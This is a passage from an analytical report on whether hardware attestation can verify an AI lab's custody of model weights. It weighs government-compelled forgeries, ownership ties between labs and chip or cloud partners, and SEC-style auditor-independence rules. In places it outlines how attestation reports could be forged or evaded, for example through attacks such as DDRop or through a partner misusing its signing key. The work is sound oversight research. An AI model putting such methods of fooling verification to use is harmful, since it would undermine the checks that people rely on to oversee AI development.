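Companies sometimes fight these orders. Apple contested the FBI's request in public and has twice challenged the British government. A company can also ask the secret court that supervises FISA to set aside a directive. Yahoo tried this in 2007, under a temporary law that preceded section 702, and lost in 2008. The public learned only in 2014 that the government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day. A right to go to court therefore protects A best when the hearing is public, the company is rich and the order would hurt its business. V might be less willing to fight for long over a single certificate that none of its customers would notice.

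Secrecy also tends to fail as more people learn of an order. Suppose that *n* people know about it, and that each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that it stays secret for *t* years is

0.99ⁿᵗ

If 10 people know about the order, it has about a 60% chance of staying secret for five years, but the chance falls to about 8% if 50 people know. The real figures can only be guessed, and leaks are not independent, because one person's silence may depend on everyone else's.

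The difference between small and large groups still seems right. Removing a feature from millions of British accounts involved many people and attracted immediate attention, and newspapers reported the notice to Apple within weeks. Crypto AG kept the worst of its secret for decades, although its machines were all over the world. Signing one certificate might involve only a handful of V's staff, a few lawyers and the officials who wanted it. V can involve more people by requiring several people from different countries to approve each use of the root key, which would also give each of them a chance to object.

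A leak may come too late to protect the weights, since nobody can take back a copy. But the leak would still matter to a government that used a forgery to satisfy a treaty partner. The partner would have reason to doubt every earlier report, and V's foreign customers might leave. This threat is more convincing for a country that sells chips and cloud services to most of the world than for one that sells mainly at home.

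The reply that a state could get the weights more directly is persuasive if the state wants to steal them. A government with authority over L can use a search warrant, an access order or pressure on L's executives. Even a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an engineer. But the reply offers A little reassurance if A fears that a state will vouch falsely for L as its national champion. That state already has what it needs from L and wants only A's approval.

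### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a government compelling a company to forge an attestation report. Neither the FBI nor the British government is known to have asked a company to certify a false measurement or a chip that does not exist.

Like the chip makers' own clean record, this is weak evidence, and a government that could compel a forgery could usually also forbid the company to discuss it. A could learn more by asking V which government orders the law in V's country would let it disclose, who would have to approve a signature made under such an order, and whether V would stop signing for the affected product if it lost in court. V might not be free to keep every promise it made, but a company that refused to discuss these questions would be a poor choice of root.

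## When the lab being checked is also a cloud or chip partner

A company might cheat for the lab being checked because it owns part of that lab, even if no government orders it to. Many companies that make chips for AI labs or house their machines now own shares in those labs, and some also train competing models.

Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to describe those ties to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies had bought about $26.0 billion of its shares in a concurrent private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that five of the seven already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon didn't take part, but it already owned more of Anthropic than Google does.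 Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, cites the final prospectus for their stakes, 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from NVIDIA and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank's stake had reached about 13% by November, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Amazon owns roughly 5%, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27%. That was its share after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it may be lower now that OpenAI has issued more shares.

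| Developer | Main chips | Who hosts the weights | Ownership ties | Who would sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google TPUs | Google | Its parent company holds 13.4% of Anthropic | Nobody for current TPUs; AMD and presumably Google on a model due in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs; AMD GPUs to come | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, smaller stakes for the other six companies | Amazon for Trainium servers; NVIDIA with Intel or AMD for most GPU servers; nobody for current TPUs |
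| OpenAI | NVIDIA GPUs; AMD, Google and its own chips to come | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Microsoft up to 27%, SoftBank 13%, Amazon 5%, a smaller stake for NVIDIA | NVIDIA with Intel or AMD; unclear for its own chips |
| Meta | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, its own MTIA chips | Mostly Meta | No large stake held by a supplier | NVIDIA with Intel or AMD; unclear for MTIA |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, its own Maia chips | Microsoft | Holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | NVIDIA with Intel or AMD; unclear for Maia |
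| Amazon | Its own Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs | Amazon | Holds stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI | Amazon, joined by NVIDIA on GPU servers |
| xAI | NVIDIA GPUs | SpaceX, its parent company | NVIDIA invested before SpaceX took it over | NVIDIA with Intel or AMD |

Every developer in the table either hosts its own weights or has a host among its shareholders.

Ownership of the machines can be complicated too. The news site Forkast describes a company set up to buy Google TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom backing the debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom can also lend Anthropic money to pay its chip rent. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights their shares don't, including over what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay the rent, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights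 to pressure Anthropic. Anyone checking the lab should ask whether a lessor or lender could ever take back a machine that holds the weights.

### What a partner would gain and what it could do

A partner that owns shares in L has a reason to lie for L, but it needs a signing key or control of the machine to do so. Motive and means are easy to confuse here because companies often defend such stakes by saying that they carry no control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's "strategic business partners" mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote but generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Without votes, Google and Amazon have less say in what Anthropic does. But they still gain as much as any other shareholder if the share price rises, and neither needs a vote to misuse its own signing key.

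The earlier argument that a chip maker wouldn't risk its reputation assumed that it had little to gain. Let *S* be the value of a partner's stake in L, *a* the fraction of L's value that an honest bad finding would destroy, and *b* the fraction that an exposed forgery would destroy. Let *R* be what exposure would cost the partner in the rest of its business, and *p* the chance of exposure. For a partner that cares only about money, forgery pays when

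S × a > p × (S × b + R)

At the offering price, Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $147 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad finding would cost Anthropic 5% of its value, that an exposed forgery would cost it 30%, and that exposure would cost the partner another $100 billion. Google would profit from a forgery, on average, if the chance of exposure were below about 5%. AMD, which bought $2.5 billion of shares, would profit only if the chance were below about 0.12%.

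AMD's sales probably matter more than its shares. According to Forkast, its pledge to invest up to $5 billion came alongside a deal for two gigawatts of its GPUs, which should be worth many times as much. Amazon and Google also have large sales at stake. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. L would owe this money even after a bad audit, so the commitments give Amazon and Google less motive for forgery than their size suggests, unless the audit threatened L's ability to pay.

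A partner with a large stake in the lab also has a good reason to protect the weights, because a theft could lower the value of that stake. A can therefore expect Amazon to work hard to keep Anthropic's weights from being stolen. But if a thief succeeded, Amazon would want to fix the leak and would also gain from hiding it from A. So A has more reason to trust such a partner to protect the weights than to report a theft.

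Some partners might want the weights for themselves. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models compete with Anthropic's. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the large technology companies' stakes in labs as hedges on their own AI work. Anthropic's prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that they may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help their own products. It doesn't accuse anyone of wanting to copy the weights, but a host that did copy them would have good reason to help A believe that nobody had.

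### If nobody has a stake in anybody else

Suppose first that L, V and C have no ties except ordinary sales. V's statements about its chips and C's statements about its building then count as independent evidence, but L's statements do not. L's statements include the most important ones for ruling out a secret copy: that the approved software doesn't leak the weights, that the key service follows its rules, and that no readable copy exists elsewhere.

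Ordinary sales can still be large. SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. SpaceX presumably wants to keep a customer that pays $15 billion a year. But inter.capital, an investment site, reports that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could rent the machines to another customer or use them for xAI.

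SpaceX isn't among the Anthropic shareholders named above, and it owns a rival lab, xAI, so it has less reason than Amazon to help Anthropic deceive A. But it also has no Anthropic shares that would lose value if somebody copied the weights, and xAI might find the weights useful. A host whose claims about L are easier for A to believe may therefore be a greater threat to L. Attested hardware is a sensible response because L needs protection from C, and A can use the same reports that L relies on.

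Even this example isn't free of ties, because the clusters use NVIDIA's GPUs and NVIDIA owns shares in Anthropic.

### If the cloud company owns part of the lab

Now suppose that C owns part of L, while V has no ties to either. A can no longer treat the following as independent evidence:

- C's assurance that nobody has opened or altered the server
- C's account of when it installed V's firmware repairs
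- the closed start-up code that C supplies, and the reference values for it
- the results of C's verifier and the rules of C's key service, if L uses them

V's certificate still shows that the signing key came from a genuine chip. But C could use an attack such as DDRop or Mior to make that chip sign a false measurement, even if V doesn't want to help L.

Anthropic's use of Microsoft's cloud is an example. In November 2025, The Information (2025) reported that Microsoft and NVIDIA would invest in Anthropic and that Anthropic would spend $30 billion on Azure. If A accepted a result from Azure's own attestation service about Anthropic's machines there, A would be relying on an Anthropic shareholder for the building, some of the start-up code and the attestation result itself.

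A can take back some of this fairly easily by running its own verifier and insisting that L keep its keys elsewhere. Securing the building is harder, because A would need its own seals and cameras there, and C, which has other customers to consider, might refuse.

### If the chip maker owns part of the lab

If the chip vendor owns part of the lab and the cloud operator does not, an auditor can still learn something from the cloud operator about the building and who has entered it. But the auditor loses the vendor's independent word that the chip isolates its memory, that the vendor has certified only genuine chips, that it hasn't used a saved copy of a chip's secret, and that the published reference values and revocation records are accurate. If the vendor also runs the verifier, the auditor loses that independent check too.

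On a GPU server, it matters which chip maker has ties to the lab. If the server has an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, AMD's root is more dangerous to misuse than NVIDIA's, because a false processor report could be enough to hide an unprotected machine. NVIDIA, however, has probably invested more than AMD in the leading labs.

Intel wasn't one of the companies that bought Anthropic shares in November, so A could ask Anthropic to run the model under audit on servers with Intel processors. But TEE.fail and DDRop both produced forged Intel reports. Intel processors are a good choice if A worries about AMD's motives and trusts whoever holds the machine. If A worries more about the host, it may be better off with AMD and up-to-date firmware. Intel also has ties of its own. NVIDIA agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, and SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, had agreed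 to buy $2 billion the month before.

A lab can also become a part-owner of its chip maker. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. The warrant doesn't give OpenAI access to AMD's signing keys, and a minority shareholder can't order AMD to forge an attestation. But AMD might find it harder to refuse such a request from a customer that could become one of its largest shareholders.

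TSMC and Micron, which also bought Anthropic shares, hold no attestation roots. TSMC makes chips for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, so in principle it could alter several companies' products. Doing so to help one lab pass an audit would be very difficult, and TSMC would be risking nearly all its business for the sake of a comparatively small investment. The example is more useful as a warning about second roots, because two chips can carry keys from different companies and still come from the same factory.

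### If one company fills every role

Google DeepMind trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, which Google designs and keeps mostly in its own data centres, so L, V and C are all Google. If A asks for evidence about Gemini's weights on today's TPUs, every statement in the chain comes from Google, and A's only independent evidence is what it can observe itself.

Google designs Titan, the security chip that serves as the root of trust in its servers. In a 2017 blog post, Google said that Titan checks a machine's start-up firmware before the main processor can run it. Google gives each Titan chip unique secret material during manufacture and records it in a registry. When a chip asks for a certificate, several Google administrators have to approve the request together, and Google's certificate authority checks the request against the registry. A chip's keys depend on a hash of its firmware,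 so a chip with altered firmware can't use its old identity.

This protects well against a thief or one corrupt administrator, but it offers no protection against a decision by Google, which owns the registry and the certificate authority and employs the administrators. Google built the system mainly to check its own machines. Apple is unusual in using Titan to protect an outside service, and it had the bargaining power to also ask for a public ledger.

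elsiejang1 lists a built-in root of trust and secure start-up on seventh-generation TPUs, but found no public evidence that TPUs encrypt their memory. A lack of encryption may matter less than it sounds, because the H100 protects its memory while running by controlling access to it instead of encrypting it. The bigger problem is that customers can't yet attach a TPU to a confidential virtual machine, so no attestation report from the main processor covers the TPU.

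Google announced a remedy on 9 November 2026. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx, a new system that connects Google's accelerators to AMD processors. AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory directly. AMD says the weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and that the hardware isolates them while the TPU works. The system is due in 2027, according to *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026).

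The 8tx would give A one signature that Google doesn't control. AMD's chip would measure the software in the virtual machine, so Google couldn't swap in another program just by issuing a false certificate. But Google would presumably still certify the TPUs, and AMD's check is only as reliable as the identity it is given. Google would also have possession of the machine and control its hypervisor and start-up firmware, which researchers have used to attack AMD's protections.

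TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. Before relying on the 8tx, A would want to know whose key certifies a TPU, whether the report covers the TPU's firmware, whether the links between TPUs are encrypted, and whether outsiders can get the reference values.

There appears to be no published outside review of the 8tx or of Titan's full design. In 2022, the security company NCC Group reviewed Google's Confidential Space, a service that releases data only to attested programs, but that review didn't cover TPUs. According to AMD, Google's specialists have examined the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. That work is reassuring for most of Google's customers, but less so if Google is the lab under suspicion, because Google may understand AMD's weaknesses better than A does.

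Amazon's arrangement is simpler to describe and gives A less. Nitro is the set of Amazon-designed cards, chips and software that runs AWS's servers. A Nitro Enclave is a virtual machine carved out of a customer's larger one, with no disk, no network connection and no way for an administrator to log in. According to AWS's documentation, the Nitro hypervisor produces a report containing hashes of the enclave's image, kernel and application, with room for a nonce and a public key. The certificate chain ends at a root that is valid until 2049 and that AWS publishes, so anybody can check the signature.

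In Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own hypervisor isolates the enclave and supplies the evidence, and no processor maker's key appears in the chain, unlike in AMD's and Intel's designs. Hurst's blog, Unmitigated Risk (2026), praises Nitro Enclaves as an exception among TEEs because Amazon built them for the cloud instead of adapting a desktop technology. This is an advantage against other tenants and thieves inside the customer's company, but it doesn't help A with Amazon.

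AWS says that none of its operators can get into a Nitro server to read customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS includes this guarantee in its service terms and that a third party has verified it, but they warn that outsiders can find such restrictions hard to check. That third party, NCC Group, published its review in 2023 and found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims, though a design review can't show what AWS has installed. AWS makes the contractual promise to its customers, so if Anthropic were the customer and had asked Amazon to help deceive A, only Anthropic would be entitled to complain.

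Amazon's Trainium accelerators have no publicly documented TEE and are outside the enclave. AWS can attest that the host is running approved software before the weights are decrypted, but the accelerator that then holds the weights produces no attestation report.

For Anthropic's models on Trainium, Amazon is therefore the chip designer, the host, the signer and the owner of about 14.6% of the lab. The only separate company is L, the lab that A doubts. In one respect this is almost as bad for A as Google checking Gemini, but a forgery would need people at both Anthropic and Amazon to keep quiet.

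More labs may end up in Google's position. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all have their own chips in use or in development, and a lab that designs a chip can choose to hold its root key too. Asking for an outside keyholder would be much easier before those chips go into production than afterwards.

### What financial auditors may not do

Investors have the same problem with company accounts that A has with attestation, because they rely on a report by an auditor whom the company pays. American law deals with this partly by banning certain ties between an auditor and its client. The table applies the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) main rules on these ties to attestation, treating the company that signs the reports as the auditor and L as the client.

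| Tie | SEC rule for auditors | Nearest example in attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor owns shares in the client | Disqualifies, however few the shares | Amazon, NVIDIA and AMD own shares in Anthropic |
| The client invests in the auditor | Disqualifies | OpenAI holds a warrant for AMD's shares |
| One lends money to the other | Disqualifies, with a few exceptions such as some car loans and mortgages | Broadcom can lend to Anthropic, though it holds no attestation root |
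| The two do other business together | Usually disqualifies, unless the auditor is an ordinary customer | AWS resells Anthropic's models and keeps a fee |
| The auditor checks its own work | Disqualifies, for example if it kept the client's books | Google certifies the chips that hold Gemini |
| The client pays the auditor's fees | Allowed, but the client must disclose the amounts | L pays V for chips and C for hosting |

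Auditors may sell a client some non-audit services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them and the client discloses the fees.

Under these rules, any shareholding, even a tiny or nonvoting one, would disqualify a root. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD could not vouch for Anthropic. Intel might be able to, if selling processors didn't count as doing business together.

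The history of these rules shows the danger of relying on an auditor's reputation. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Thousands of other clients depended on Andersen's good name, but it approved Enron's misleading accounts anyway and collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out. Congress then banned auditors from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit.

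A small stake is less worrying in a chip maker than in an auditor, though. An auditor makes hundreds of judgements about a particular client, and a financial tie can bias each one without anybody deciding to cheat. A chip signs its measurements automatically, usually with a key that V certified before it knew who would use the chip, so V's shares in L can't influence the signature unless somebody deliberately interferes.

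Auditors are also easier to replace. A large company can usually choose among four big firms and several smaller ones, whereas a lab that wants attested GPUs has little choice but NVIDIA. If A applied the SEC's ban strictly, it might have no hardware evidence left.

In other ways, A is worse off than an investor. Auditors need a licence, a public board inspects their work, and investors can sue them. Nobody licenses attestation roots, and V owes A no duty of care that A could easily enforce. An auditor is also supposed to look for fraud by the client, while V promises only that its chip works as documented.

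A better rule for attestation might therefore depend on the size of the tie. A could accept a root from a company that discloses its interest in L if that interest is tiny compared with the rest of its business, and require a second source of evidence if the interest is large. By that standard, AMD's current stake in Anthropic would need only disclosure, but Amazon's and Google's stakes would need a second source of evidence.

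### What could make a partner's root acceptable

The available remedies suit different ties.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second root that measures the same software | The chip maker owns part of L, or one company fills every role | Both signers may have ties to L |
| A separate verifier and key service | The cloud company owns part of L | A forged report would still pass |
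| Public logs of certificates, firmware and reports | The chip maker owns part of L, or one company fills every role | A copied chip key leaves no trace in a log |
| Disclosed ties | Any partner with a stake | The evidence itself is no stronger |
| Direct inspection | The cloud company owns part of L, or one company fills every role | Copies held somewhere else |

A second root of trust is useful only if its signer doesn't share the first signer's motive to sign a false report. If Amazon and Google both signed a report about Anthropic, it would be much less reliable than their rivalry might suggest, because each owns more than a tenth of the lab and would lose billions if the claim proved false. That shared interest, like a shared government order, could cause both roots to fail together. The same two signatures would be better evidence about OpenAI, in which Google has no known stake, and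 better still about Meta.

Logs could cover the root certificate authority as well as the machines. Unmitigated Risk suggests that a certificate authority could run open-source, reproducibly built software on hardware that attests to what is running. Outsiders could then check the authority's behavior themselves instead of relying on a yearly audit. For example, Google could run Titan's certificate authority this way on Intel processors and publish a log entry for every certificate. Google could then issue a secret certificate only with Intel's help or by attacking Intel's hardware.

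Google could also let another company host the machines. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, writes that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs, and that some can now put them in their own data centres. TechRadar adds that Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud. If Google placed the audited copy of Gemini on 8tx systems in Oracle's buildings, AMD would sign the attestation for the processor and Oracle would control physical access. That would separate C from L, but it would put the weights in another company's building. It would not cover the copies in Google's own data centres, and Google would probably want to keep many there, since it runs Gemini for its own products. To check those, A would need to inspect Google's data centres or have assessors inside the company.

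Disclosure is the easiest option, and A could ask for it at once. A useful statement would list the signer's shares, warrants and loans, its share of L's revenue, and how much of its own revenue comes from L. It would also need regular updates, because these ties can change. AMD could still buy another $2.5 billion of Anthropic's shares as it delivers chips, according to Zinner. Lichtenberg calculates from the prospectus that Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if all its convertible notes became shares, although a cap on its ownership currently limits this. A root that A could reasonably accept one year might therefore need a second signer the next.
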